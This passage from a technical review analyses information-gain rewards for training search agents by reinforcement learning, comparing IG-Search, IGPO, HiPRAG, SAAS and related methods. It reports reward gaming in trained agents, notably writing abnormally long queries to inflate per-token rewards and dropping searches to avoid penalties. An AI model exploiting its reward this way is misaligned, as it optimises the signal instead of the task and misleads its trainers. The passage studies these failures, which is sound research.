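Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured something close to the second bracket. They sampled 20 answers to each question with and without 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words placed before it, and compared the model's accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5.5's average accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.1%. Accuracy on individual questions changed more, by an average of 2.4 points up or down after a correction for sampling noise, and it fell by 11.0 points in the worst-affected tenth of questions. Mistral Large 3's average accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, but its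 accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 9.6 points and fell by 51.6 points in the worst-affected tenth.

Random text thus leaves knowledge roughly intact on average but not on every question, and a reward is computed for each question. This is less worrying for IG-Search for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that answers the model was unsure of shifted more (a rank correlation of 0.21), so firmly known answers should be fairly stable. The effect also tends to grow with the length of the irrelevant text, and 10,000 tokens is more than the 8,192 that IG-Search allows for an entire scored context. However, the models in IG-Search are far smaller than those tested.

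IG-Search averages over three random sets of documents, which reduces the noise but introduces a bias. Suppose a known answer has a probability of 0.95 with two of the sets and 0.40 with the third. The three log-likelihoods average -0.34, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71. If the retrieved documents leave the answer at 0.95, the gain is 0.29 only because they did not lower the probability as the third set did. The logarithm falls more when a probability drops than it rises when the probability increases by the same amount, so random documents that disturb recall tend to push the gain up.

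Something like this may have happened in the Paris example. The model had just written the answer, and 0.76 seems low for a word it only had to copy. The baseline also replaces the model's summary with one about an unrelated question, which could easily make the model less likely to write "Paris" next. If so, part of the 0.13 gain is a reward for the retrieved documents not being random.

Unrelated text can also change the form of an answer. Cuconasu and colleagues had reported that adding random documents to a passage containing the answer could improve accuracy by up to about 35%. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect under the original conditions, where the prompt asked for at most five tokens and the software cut answers off after 15. With looser limits and a better prompt, the benefit vanished for several newer models. Truncated and malformed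 answers had accounted for much of the benefit. Information gain scores one exact string, so it would count a change in format as a change in knowledge.

The most important comparison for the dilution account is between random text and relevant text that contains distractions, and here the evidence favours Liang and colleagues. In the experiments that Mazuryk and colleagues repeated, passages on the right topic but without the answer predictably lowered accuracy. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) likewise found that large models coped better with random Wikipedia paragraphs than with retrieved distractors. But neither set of experiments tested models on questions they were known to be able to answer already. In the first set, the context included the answer, and in the second, the models scored only about 0.02 out of 1 for word overlap without documents.

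Nguyen and colleagues ran a closer test, adding ten random documents to the ten that each method had retrieved. Results barely changed on ODEX, where the model already did well, but accuracy fell sharply for most methods on LCA and the fact-checking benchmark DialFact. Random documents seem to do the least harm where the model knows the most, as the baseline requires.

When Liang and colleagues used an empty baseline instead of random documents, the trained model averaged 0.403, the same as with no gain reward. When they used the lowest-ranked results for the same query as the baseline, it averaged 0.414. Random documents are the best of these options for training, even if they are not perfectly neutral.

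### How many searches this affects

Liang and colleagues plot every gain in a training batch, before any filtering, at three points in training. In the table below, the shares above 0.5 are the total minus the other two rows.

| Share of search steps | Step 50 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain within 0.5 of zero | 36% | 28% |
| Gain below -0.5 | about 27% | about 27% |
| Gain above 0.5 | about 37% | about 45% |

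They write that the near-zero gains come "predominantly from model-proficient questions", their term for known questions, but give no count to support this. One could check it by having the model answer each question closed-book several times, labeling the question known or unknown based on those answers, and plotting the gains for the two groups separately.

Their other results allow a rough check of whether known questions could supply most of the near-zero gains. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model answers 10.6% of Natural Questions and 14.9% of HotpotQA correctly without search, or about 13% when weighted by the sizes of the two training sets. A model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine reaches about 21%. To supply more than half of the near-zero gains at step 50, known questions would have to account for over 18% of all search steps. If 13% of questions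 are known, the model would have to search more on them than on the others. If 21% are known, about 86% of the searches on them would need to have near-zero gains.

So "predominantly" could be right, but only by a small margin. Exact match misses some answers that the model knows but phrases differently, which makes the claim more likely to be true. These scores also come from evaluation questions, and the share the model knows may differ among training questions.

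Gains can also be near zero because a vague query on a hard question returns nothing useful, or because a second search repeats what the first one found. Of the four searches that Liang and colleagues show for the Best Picture question, three have gains of 0.12, 0.08 and -0.04. After training, a second search on a single-lookup question has an average gain of only 0.24.

The gains below -0.5 are harder to explain. In these cases, the retrieved documents reduced the answer's per-token probability to less than 61% of its baseline. Liang and colleagues generally treat a negative gain as a sign of a poor query, but the share of clearly negative gains stayed about the same while the average gain rose from 0.27 at step 50 to 0.58 at step 200. That rise suggests the queries were improving, so the share of negative gains should have fallen if poor queries were the main cause.

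The large negative gains may occur because the model learns more answers as training goes on, leaving more questions where the gain can rise only slightly but fall a lot. Averaging over answer variants may also contribute, but neither explanation is established. The printed examples include only one negative gain on a known question, and at -0.24 it is too small to count as a large one, so there is no direct evidence of how many of the large negative gains come from known questions.

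### What should change with larger models

Liang and colleagues publish the distribution of gains only for their 3-billion-parameter model, so anything about larger models is inference. The ceiling on the gain should matter more for larger models because they know more answers and are likely to be more confident in them. If the baseline probability of "Paris" rose from 0.76 to 0.98, the largest possible gain would fall from 0.28 to 0.02. A greater share of searches on the same training questions should therefore produce almost no gain.

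Negative gains from stray dates and irrelevant passages should move closer to zero as models get larger. *NeoQA* (2025) tested models on invented news events, which they could not have memorised, and added up to 80 irrelevant articles. The smallest models, Phi-3 mini and Qwen2.5 7B, lost the most accuracy, and larger ones held up better. But the results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 suggest that size offers little protection against a plausible false statement. For a large model, the typical gain on a known question may be very close to zero, with an occasional large negative gain when a search returns a page with false information.

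The available training results are compatible with a weaker signal in larger models. IG-Search extends AutoRefine, which has no gain reward, and outperforms it by 3.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.5 at 3 billion, 2.1 at 7 billion and 2.3 at 14 billion. These figures are weak evidence about the raw reward, because the decline stops at 7 billion and IG-Search uses a filtered reward. Harder training questions could also cancel the effect of size, because the maximum gain depends on how well the model knows the particular answers it is training on.

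## What the reward is meant to measure: good queries, useful documents or the need to search

Whether the gain of -0.24 on the Eiffel Tower question is an error depends on what the designer wanted to measure. "How well the agent searches" could mean any of the following:

- Query quality: was this a sensible query for finding the answer?
- Document usefulness: did the retrieved documents make this particular model more likely to answer correctly?
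- Need to search: would the model have failed without searching?

Query quality shouldn't depend on what the searcher already knows. "Eiffel Tower completion year" is as good a query from a historian as from a child. One can also measure query quality without the model's probabilities, for instance by tracking how often the retrieved documents contain the gold answer, as Liang and colleagues do. The passages printed for the Paris and Eiffel questions both contain it, yet their information gains are 0.13 and -0.24. A near-zero gain on a known question is therefore wrong as a measure of query quality.

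A document's usefulness depends on the reader. An article on Paris is of little use to someone who already knows the capital of France, so the near-zero gain is roughly right as a measure of usefulness. It is only approximate because IG-Search compares the article with random documents and scores a fixed wording of the answer.

For the need to search, a near-zero gain is informative but ambiguous. The vague query "best picture movies" had a gain of 0.08, not far from the 0.13 for Paris, on a question that every rollout got wrong. The baseline is a better guide than the gain. With random documents in its context, the model already gave Paris a high probability and Maximilian Wundt a very low one, so only the Wundt question called for a search. (Dr. Free, another training method, uses the gain to judge questions and not queries.)

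Liang and colleagues clearly want to reward query quality. They argue that, with a fixed retriever, the documents directly reflect the quality of the query, and they apply the gain only to the query's tokens. So on questions the model can already answer, their reward measures how useful the documents are, and they treat that as query quality.

### The dispute over negative gains

Liang and colleagues call the negative gain on the Eiffel question "spurious". Hu and colleagues describe negative gains in general as "not a failure mode but a desirable penalty signal". The case for a penalty has four steps:

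1. A negative gain means the correct answer became less probable.
2. The documents were therefore bad.
3. The query was responsible for the documents.
4. Penalising the query will improve the agent's searching.

Both sides accept the first step but disagree about the second, largely because they have different documents in mind. Hu and colleagues are thinking of misleading or "poisoned" text. In their example, the question is whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. The agent searches for the two names and finds passages on a Crowded House song called "Instinct", on instinctive behaviour in animals and on *Popular Mechanics*. It decides that *Instinct* is a song and wrongly answers no. The gain is -0.915, so the probability of the correct answer fell to 40% of its earlier value. A penalty seems fair here, since adding the word "magazine" to the search might well have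 found the right page. The Eiffel passage, by contrast, was accurate and on topic, and the model still answered correctly.

The gain is negative for both searches, so its sign doesn't distinguish them. Its size doesn't help much either, because IG-Search averages over the tokens of the answer and InfoReasoner does not. Summed over four digits instead of averaged, the Eiffel loss of 0.24 would be 0.96, slightly more than the *Instinct* loss of 0.915.

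Hu and colleagues' theory is also a poor fit for questions the model can already answer. It assumes that the model's reading of new evidence outweighs its prior beliefs, though they acknowledge that real models may show confirmation bias. The assumption is least plausible when the model already has a firm belief, as it does on these questions.

The third step, blaming the query, fails when the document collection is incomplete. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked the 2018 Wikipedia collection that many of these methods use. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on documents that the collection lacked, so even a perfect query could not have retrieved all the evidence. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once during training, and 831 of them in every rollout. Some of those answers were probably guesses,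 but many must have come from memory. A good query on such a question may well return something irrelevant, and the gain then reflects the gaps in the collection more than the quality of the query.

In the fourth step, an agent can escape penalties by searching less instead of better (search avoidance, covered in the next section). Learning to search less would be bad even when the documents really are misleading. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested agents on collections in which several documents repeated the same claim. The repetitions filled the top results, and the agents stopped early. With one repetition, 53 to 72% of rollouts reached the primary evidence, but with eight, only 20 to 31% did. The agents weighed the evidence well once they had it, but they needed another search to find it.

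So both groups are right about their own examples, Hu and colleagues about *Instinct* and Liang and colleagues about the Eiffel Tower. Their positions are closer than the quotations suggest, because IG-Search keeps a tenth of each negative gain beyond -0.5.

### Training agents to skip needless searches

If the model already knows the answer, a designer may want it not to search at all. Outcome rewards do not teach this. *SAAS* trained an agent with a reward based only on its final answers, and the share of rollouts with no search fell almost to zero within 50 steps. Eventually, about half of all searches came after the agent already had enough evidence.

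The simplest remedy is to penalize each search. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a method called OTC that adds a penalty for tool use to the training objective. OTC's standard is the fewest calls among the correct attempts in a group, and *CARE-PO* (2026) objects that this standard drifts as the policy changes. If every correct attempt includes a needless search, the minimum includes it too, so OTC fails to detect it. Cutting calls can also reduce accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports a 14.2% drop for OTC in a comparison using a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

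Other methods try to find out what the model knows. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), IKEA trains on a balanced mix of questions that the model can and cannot answer from memory, and rewards correct answers that use fewer retrievals. R1-Searcher++ adds a module that rewrites retrieved facts as if the model had recalled them, so that the model needs fewer lookups later.

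*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests each search separately. The agent gets its query again as a standalone question, with no documents, and a second language model compares the reply with what the agent concluded after searching. If the two match, the search was unnecessary. Another model checks the steps where the agent relied on memory, and an error there counts as a missing search. A rollout with a correct, well-formatted answer earns a bonus proportional to its share of steps with neither fault.

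Their headline result is a fall in unnecessary searches from over 27% of searches in earlier systems to 2.3%. Most of that fall did not come from the bonus. With the same model, training algorithm and output format but no bonus, the rate was already 5.2%. The more useful finding comes from a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Bonus for avoiding | Accuracy | Unnecessary searches | Missing searches |
|---|---|---|---|
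| Neither (no bonus) | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Unnecessary searches only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Missing searches only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from discouraging reliance on faulty memory. Discouraging needless searches alone made the model slightly less accurate.

*SAAS* compares whole rollouts instead of single steps. The agent attempts each question several times with search disabled and several times with it enabled. If enough of the attempts without search succeed, every search on that question is penalized. If none of them succeeds but some attempts with search do, only searches beyond the smallest sufficient number are penalized. There is no penalty on other questions or for rollouts with wrong answers. The labels have to be recomputed during training because the share of questions answerable without search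 rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

The resulting 3-billion-parameter agent averages 1.13 searches per question, compared with 1.47 for Search-R1, and is more accurate (45.8% compared with 41.2%). On TriviaQA it averages 0.66 searches, so it must answer at least a third of those questions without searching. On Musique, where the model can answer few questions from memory, it averages 1.62 searches.

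Search counts from different papers are hard to compare. Wu and colleagues report 1.75 searches for HiPRAG and 2.45 for Search-R1, while *SAAS* reports 1.89 and 1.47, which reverses the order. Most of the difference is in the Search-R1 baseline, since HiPRAG's figure is similar in both papers.

Agents are also unreliable at reporting what they know. In an example from *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), which likewise compares attempts with and without the tool, a model with search available writes that it isn't immediately familiar with the album *Donker Mag* and looks it up. Without search, the same model readily recalls that the album is by Die Antwoord.

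Needless searching can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. *KnowGPO*, which proposes a variant of GRPO, gives an example in which an agent trained with ordinary GRPO found the correct answer, continued for four more turns and replaced it with a wrong one. On questions that only the KnowGPO agent solved, it averaged 9.83 turns, against 11.55 for the GRPO agent. This comparison somewhat overstates KnowGPO's advantage, because the GRPO agent by definition failed on all of those questions and failed attempts tend to run long.

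### Could a gain reward do the same job?

Hu and colleagues write that their approach "encourages the model to search only when it lacks confidence". But an agent that skips the search receives no gain, and an agent that searches for an answer it already knows receives a gain of about zero, so the reward is nearly the same either way. To discourage the unnecessary search, the designer would have to subtract a penalty for searching. Liang and colleagues' version of the reward even encourages it, because a rollout earns extra if its summaries of retrieved documents contain the gold answer, and an agent that answers from memory has no such summaries.

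A gain reward may still reduce repeated searches. IG-Search averages 1.3 searches on single-lookup questions, against 2.0 for AutoRefine, the same system without the gain reward. On questions that need several lookups, the averages are 2.4 and 2.3. Liang and colleagues conclude that the agent learns "when to search and when to stop". The figures support the claim about when to stop. But an agent that almost always searches once and sometimes twice would average about 1.3, so the figure does not show that the agent ever skips the first search. The second search may also become unnecessary because the first query is better.

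An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that their agent seldom skips the first search either. They varied the number of turns allowed, and in their published algorithm each turn is either a search or an answer. The agent got 30.2% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions right with two turns, but only 1.6% with one. Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* that an untrained model of the same size answers 25.0% of them correctly without searching. The most likely explanation is that Hu and colleagues' agent used its only turn to search on nearly every question, including many it could have answered.

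In the broadest comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained IGPO and Search-R1 under the same conditions. IGPO rewards the gain since the previous turn, while Search-R1 rewards only the final answer. "Hermes" and "XML" are two formats for writing a search call.

| Model and format | Searches, Search-R1 | Searches, IGPO | Accuracy, Search-R1 | Accuracy, IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 1.72 | 2.99 | 49.5% | 49.1% |
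| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 2.09 | 2.72 | 45.2% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, XML | 2.13 | 1.92 | 42.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 2.11 | 2.01 | 39.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, XML | 1.99 | 1.00 | 45.5% | 29.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gain reward pushes agents to search too much, because it dominates the update whenever the final answer is wrong. But IGPO searched more than Search-R1 only with the Hermes format, and less in the other three settings. The average of 1.00 searches in the last row doesn't look like good judgement about when to search. Accuracy on Musique fell to 6.9%, against 25.2% for Search-R1, as expected if the agent searched once for every question.

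They also tested query quality directly for the first row of the table. At each step they had the untrained model write a query from the same search history, then counted how many of the relevant documents each query found. The IGPO agent's queries found 43.1% and the untrained model's 43.6%. The gain reward had led the agent to search more, but not to write better queries. This result is weaker evidence against IG-Search, which applies the gain to the query alone and reports that its searches retrieve the answer increasingly often.

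Xiong and colleagues instead treat low usefulness as evidence that further searching is pointless, so nobody has to decide whether the query was bad. Their system, DeepControl, rates retrieved evidence by how new it is and how much it helps. If the rating stays low for several searches in a row during training, a controller sends the agent a message to stop. If recent evidence was useful but the model still gives the gold answer a low score, the controller sends a message to search once more. Without these messages, average accuracy fell from 41.1% to 38.0%.

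### Hard cases

The table compares the gain with each possible target in cases where they differ, or where the agent cannot tell them apart in advance.

| Case | Gain | Query quality | Document usefulness | Need to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a belief that is correct | Near zero | Good | Low | Low, in hindsight |
| Out-of-date memory, current gold answer | High | Good | High | High |
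| Confident wrong belief, model accepts the evidence | High | Good | High | High |
| Confident wrong belief, model ignores the evidence | Near zero | Good | Low | High |
| Vague query, lucky result | High | Poor | High | High |

A check looks wasteful only after it has confirmed the answer. The agent in the Paris example wrote "Let me verify" before it searched. If it checks every answer it is 90% sure of, one check in ten should find a mistake and earn a large gain. In the earlier example of a reader with 90% confidence, the average gain over both possibilities was 0.033 nats. Over many questions, a gain reward could therefore teach an agent to check its doubtful answers, as long as it can tell which ones are doubtful. The designer still has to decide how much to penalize each check, and for that reader any penalty above 0.033 would rule it out. An agent can also check too much. *KARL* (2026)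 describes a model, GLM 4.5 Air, that kept verifying until it had used all 200 of its permitted steps and never gave an answer. Reinforcement learning reduced the redundant checks in KARL's own agent without eliminating verification.

When a model's memory is out of date, whether the gain is a good reward depends on the date of the gold answer. If the gold answer is current, the gain is high, as it should be. But suppose a training question asks for the British prime minister and the stored answer, from 2018, is Theresa May. A model trained in 2024 will recall a later prime minister. A page from the 2018 Wikipedia will then produce a large gain by making the model's answer less current, and an up-to-date web page might produce a negative one. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) treats answering from memory as a fault when the question calls for current information. An agent trained on a frozen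 encyclopedia has little opportunity to learn to avoid this fault, and Liang and colleagues list the lack of current information among their limitations.

An agent can't tell a confident wrong belief from a confident right one, so it faces the same decision in both cases. Suppose its belief is wrong and it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05. If the documents raise this to 0.60, the gain is 2.48 and all three targets agree. If the agent keeps its belief and the probability rises only to 0.06, the gain is 0.18, about the same as for Paris, although the search was necessary and the query was good. HiPRAG's test would also wrongly mark this search as unnecessary, because the agent's conclusion after searching repeats the mistake in its answer from memory, so the two match.

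Luck can also reverse the ranking of two queries. In the Best Picture example, one agent searched for "movie directors 1990s" and got a list that included Steven Spielberg. The gold answer was Robert Zemeckis, and the gain was -0.04. If the gold answer had been Spielberg, this aimless query would probably have earned a clear positive gain, larger than that of the precise query that found *Forrest Gump*. Even the first Wundt query's gain was partly luck, because the passage named Wilhelm Wundt's father before the agent had asked about him.

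## How misleading gains are reinforced or penalised in training

A gain changes the model only through the advantage, the weight that training gives each piece of text. IG-Search keeps GRPO's usual advantage and adds a term for the tokens of each search query:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,p} = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_i + \alpha \cdot \dfrac{\widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_t}{|Q_t|} & \text{if token } p \text{ belongs to query } t, \\ \hat{A}_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

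Here $\hat{A}_i$ is the ordinary advantage of rollout $i$, $|Q_t|$ is the number of tokens in the query, and $\alpha$ is a weight, which Liang and colleagues set to 0.3. The tilde on IG means that they filter and rescale the gain first. The table shows the effect the raw gains would have, assuming plausible token counts for the three queries.

| Query | Gain | Added to the whole query | Tokens | Added to each token |
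|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital of France | +0.13 | +0.039 | 3 | +0.0130 |
| Eiffel Tower completion year | -0.24 | -0.072 | 5 | -0.0144 |
| father of modern experimental psychology | +1.72 | +0.516 | 5 | +0.1032 |

The errors on the two known questions look negligible next to an outcome advantage. In the earlier example, where two of five rollouts were correct, the advantage was +1.22 for a correct rollout and -0.82 for an incorrect one. Adding -0.0144 changes either figure by less than 2%, so training would still make a correct rollout's Eiffel query more likely.

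### When every rollout is correct

A model that knows the answer usually gets it right in every rollout. The outcome advantage is then zero, so the only training signal on the query's tokens is the -0.0144, apart from a weak penalty for drifting from the original model. Training therefore makes a sensible query less likely, even though every rollout that used it succeeded. On the Paris question, training reinforces a search the model did not need.

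Liang and colleagues present this independence from the outcome as a strength, because a good query can earn credit even when every rollout in its group fails. They discuss only such groups, but the formula works the same way when every rollout succeeds. That isn't always harmful. If all five rollouts succeed because their searches found something the model didn't know, the gain is large and rightly rewards the queries.

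In IG-Search, five correct rollouts can receive different rewards, because a rollout also earns a bonus if its summaries contain the gold answer. Suppose four rollouts search and summarise the answer, while the fifth answers from memory. GRPO gives the four an advantage of +0.5 and the fifth -2.0, whatever the size of the bonus, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In such a group, the pressure to search is far stronger than anything the gain adds. A misleading gain therefore acts without this pressure mainly when all the rollouts search and find the answer. This is probably common, since the Search-R1 model that Lin and colleagues examined searched on every question.

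IG-Search also adds the gain term without comparing it within the group, whereas GRPO subtracts the group's average from the outcome reward. If five rollouts send the same Eiffel query, all five gains will be close to -0.24 and training will make all five queries less likely. A rollout that skips the search has no gain term, so a search needs a gain above zero to be favoured. On a known question, the sign of a very small number can therefore determine whether training nudges the agent towards searching or away from it.

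### Normalisation makes small errors large

Wang and colleagues normalise the gains in IGPO the way GRPO normalises outcomes:

$$\tilde{r}_{i,t} = \frac{\mathrm{IG}_{i,t} - \mu_{\mathrm{IG}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{IG}}}.$$

The mean $\mu_{\mathrm{IG}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\mathrm{IG}}$ cover the gains from every turn of every rollout in the group. IGPO normalises outcome rewards separately. For each turn, it then adds up the normalised rewards from that turn to the end of the rollout and gives the total to everything the model wrote in that turn, including its reasoning.

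Suppose four rollouts each search once and then correctly answer a question whose answer the model already knew. Their gains have a mean of -0.035 and a standard deviation of 0.135.

| | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.13 | -0.24 | 0.02 | -0.05 |
| Normalised gain | +1.23 | -1.52 | +0.41 | -0.11 |
| Gain if ten times larger | 1.30 | -2.40 | 0.20 | -0.50 |
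| Normalised gain | +1.23 | -1.52 | +0.41 | -0.11 |

Normalisation hides whether the four differences were trivial or large. The gain of -0.24 becomes -1.52 on every token of the turn, about 100 times the -0.0144 from IG-Search's formula. This penalty is also heavier than the -0.82 for a wrong answer in the earlier group. The outcome reward doesn't counteract it because all four answers are correct.

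Dividing by the standard deviation cannot enlarge differences between right-or-wrong rewards this much. In a group of five that does not tie, the standard deviation of these rewards is at least 0.4, so the division multiplies differences by at most 2.5. With 16 rollouts, the number IGPO uses, the limit is about 4.1. Gains have no such limit, since a standard deviation of 0.135 multiplies differences by 7.4 and one of 0.01 multiplies them by 100. Gains also almost never tie exactly, so fewer groups have zero advantage under IGPO than under GRPO. Wang and colleagues count this in IGPO's favour, but zero may well be the right update if the model could have answered from memory in every rollout.

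A milder form of this problem exists for outcome rewards, because the division in GRPO gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight compared with medium ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified biases in GRPO and proposed a version without the division. Bay and Yearick show that, for a question the model answers correctly with probability $p$, GRPO weights a small improvement by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, while the version without the division uses a constant weight of 1. The GRPO weight is 2 at $p = 0.5$, 4.6 at $p = 0.95$ and 10 at $p = 0.99$. Groups split evenly between correct and incorrect answers still produce the largest updates, but easy questions count for more than they would without the division.

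*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports that on easy questions, comparing rollouts within a group tends to credit correct answers too much and penalise wrong ones too little. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but does not remove it.

Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, object to a different part of IGPO's normalisation, namely that it pools gains from different turns. A first search usually has a larger gain than later ones because the agent starts with no evidence. In a shared pool, an average first search therefore looks good and an average third search looks bad. If searches at turn $t$ have an average gain of $\mu_t$ and the pool's average is $\bar{\mu}$, the expected normalised gain at that turn is

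$$\frac{\mu_t - \bar{\mu}}{\sigma_{\text{pool}}},$$

which has nothing to do with the quality of any particular query. Chen and colleagues instead compare each search only with searches that other rollouts made at the same turn. Their complete method also rescales the sum of later gains, so that long rollouts do not get larger advantages, and varies the limit on how far one update can move the model. The table gives exact match for a 4-billion-parameter model.

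| Training method | Several lookups | One lookup |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no gain reward | 46.0% | 55.0% |
| IGPO | 44.9% | 55.1% |
| IGPO with same-turn comparison | 46.3% | 55.6% |
| Complete A²TGPO | 48.1% | 56.4% |

On questions that need several lookups, pooled gains did worse than no gains, and same-turn comparison brought the score back to about GRPO's level. IGPO slightly outperformed GRPO on the two other models that Chen and colleagues tested, which weakens this evidence against IGPO. Their formula for IGPO also pools the final reward with the gains and measures changes in probability instead of log-probability. When Wang and colleagues tried that combination on their 7-billion-parameter model, it had a word-overlap score of 58.7, compared with 60.2 for the version they adopted.

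Same-turn comparison leaves the normalised values of the four rollouts in the example unchanged, because all four gains come from first searches. Chen and colleagues measured the text overlap between different rollouts on the same question and found that, after training, it was 0.86 at the first turn, on a scale from 0 to 1. When rollouts reason alike, send similar queries and get similar documents, much of the difference between their gains is probably noise. Normalisation scales that noise up to the size of a real difference. In the complete method, the normalised gain also changes the update limit, raising it by 16% for a value of +1.23 and lowering it by 19% for -1.52.

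### Agents that search less

The clearest damage to behaviour came when Liang and colleagues counted negative gains in full instead of at the default tenth of their value. The two training runs searched equally often for about 30 steps. The default run then settled at about 1.85 searches per rollout, while the run with full penalties fell steadily towards 1.0. The full-penalty run's average exact match was 0.391, lower than the 0.403 for training with no gain reward.

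Liang and colleagues call this search avoidance and describe a policy that learns to stop searching altogether. But a curve that falls towards one search per rollout suggests that the policy keeps its first search and drops later ones. At the start of the default run, the average gain was about 0.45 for a first search, close to zero for a second and lower still for a third. An agent that kept only searches with a clearly positive average gain would therefore end up with one per rollout. Shrinking the negative gains raises the average reward for a second search, which gives the agent an incentive to keep it.

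The loss of later searches does not explain all of the lost accuracy. Scores fell by about 3 points on the three single-lookup benchmarks, nearly as much as on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where they fell by almost 4. Either some rollouts skipped even the first search, or the penalties also made the agent worse at writing queries or using the results.

Small errors like the one on the Eiffel question played no part in this, because the run with full penalties still had the dead zone, which would have kept both -0.24 and 0.13 out of the update. The penalties that did reach the update were much larger. At step 50 of the default run, 15% of gains were above 3 and about 22% were between 0.5 and 3. Those gains must have contributed at least 0.56 to the overall average, which was only 0.27. If the near-zero gains roughly cancelled out, the clearly negative ones averaged -1.1 or lower. A gain of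 -1.1 means the documents cut the gold answer's probability per token to a third.

Liang and colleagues blame poorly formed queries early in training. This explanation is consistent with the early divergence between the two runs and the low gains of later searches. It is unlikely to be the whole cause, because clearly negative gains stayed just as common later in the default run. Questions whose answers the model already knew may have produced some of these negative gains, but how many is unknown.

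Faulty training questions can also produce misleading gains. Wang and colleagues give the example "Who is the author of Childhood?", whose gold answer is Leo Tolstoy. The agent searched for the book's author, and the results listed Nathalie Sarraute's *Childhood* first and Tolstoy's second. The agent chose Sarraute, and the gain for the search was -0.81. The question doesn't specify which book, so the search was reasonable and the answer defensible. According to Wang and colleagues, such questions are the main reason IGPO scored below GRPO on 3.6% of test questions.

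IGPO partially guards against unfair penalties by also crediting each turn with the gains that follow it. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent must find the birthday of a noblewoman's mother. It looks up the noblewoman (-0.39), then her parents (+0.45), then her mother's date of birth (+0.78). Before normalisation, the first search receives the sum of all three gains, +0.84. IG-Search would leave a query with such a gain at -0.39, before any filtering. IGPO's safeguard helps little when the model already knows the answer, because usually no later gain is large enough to offset the penalty.

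Subtracting the group's average also makes the agent less likely to stop searching altogether, because a group's gains can no longer all be negative. Chen and colleagues' trained agent answered without searching in only 2.5% of rollouts on questions that need several lookups and 4.5% on those that need one. Pooling gains across turns could still discourage later searches, whose gains tend to fall below the pool's average. Zhao and colleagues' results give this mixed support, since their IGPO agents searched less than the Search-R1 agents in some settings and more in others.

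### Agents that write longer queries

Liang and colleagues also trained a version that does not divide the gain by the query's length, so each token receives 0.3 times the gain. The five-token Wundt query receives 0.516 per token, or 2.6 in total. If the agent padded the query to 20 tokens and retrieved the same documents, the total would be 10.3. They report that the agent did start to write abnormally long queries, and that average exact match fell from 0.430 to 0.408.

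Questions the model can already answer contribute little to this exploit. Padding a query raises the reward only when the gain is positive and large enough to pass the dead zone, which happens mostly on knowledge-gap questions. When the gain is negative, a longer query increases the total penalty.

Padding may not explain the whole drop to 0.408, because without the division the gain counts several times more even for queries of normal length. At 0.516 per token, the Wundt gain is already 42% as large as the outcome advantage of +1.22 for a correct rollout. Liang and colleagues found that raising $\alpha$ above 0.3 also reduces accuracy, because the gain then dominates the outcome. They don't report query lengths, so the effect of padding is hard to separate from the effect of the larger gain.

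Applying the gain to more of the rollout also lowered exact match, to 0.422 when the model's reasoning was included and 0.413 when every token was. IGPO spreads each gain over the whole turn, so a misleading gain affects the reasoning as well as the query.

### Do gain rewards help because of what they measure?

Models trained with gain rewards often score higher despite these errors. The gain may identify useful searches often enough to help, but the improvement might instead come from having rewards that vary, or from reinforcement learning itself, whatever the reward measures.

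Dou argues that a gain reward helps by making rewards vary between rollouts. The CIGPO experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with two rollouts per question and a reward of -2 for malformed output. With ordinary GRPO, the model's word-overlap score rose from 0.252 to 0.430 by step 50, then fell to 0.033 at step 100 and to zero by step 150. Every output was malformed by then, so both rollouts in each group received -2, all advantages were zero and the model could not recover. With a gain reward added, the score climbed to 0.518 by step 200. Dou concludes that the gain reward prevented these ties, and that the choice between information gain and a simpler signal "may be secondary".

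Ties explain why the model kept producing malformed outputs better than they explain why it started. At step 50 only 21% of outputs were malformed, so few groups would have contained two malformed outputs. Groups with one good and one malformed output should have pushed the model towards the correct format, yet the malformed share rose to 90% over the next 50 steps. Dou acknowledges that groups of two are unusually likely to tie, and each method had only one training run. Dou also didn't test a random reward with the same variance, and the argument needs that comparison.

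The size of a gain can also matter very little in groups of two. If each rollout reads one document, normalisation turns the two gains into +1 and -1, whether they differ by 3 nats or by 0.003. On a known question, the normalised gains therefore vary a lot but carry hardly any information.

Results from IG-Search count against variance as a general explanation. Full-strength penalties make the rewards vary more, but they lowered accuracy. Gains measured against an empty baseline also vary from search to search, but training with them gave the same accuracy (0.403) as training with no gain reward. However, training without the gain did not collapse in that setting, so there was no deadlock for extra variance to prevent.

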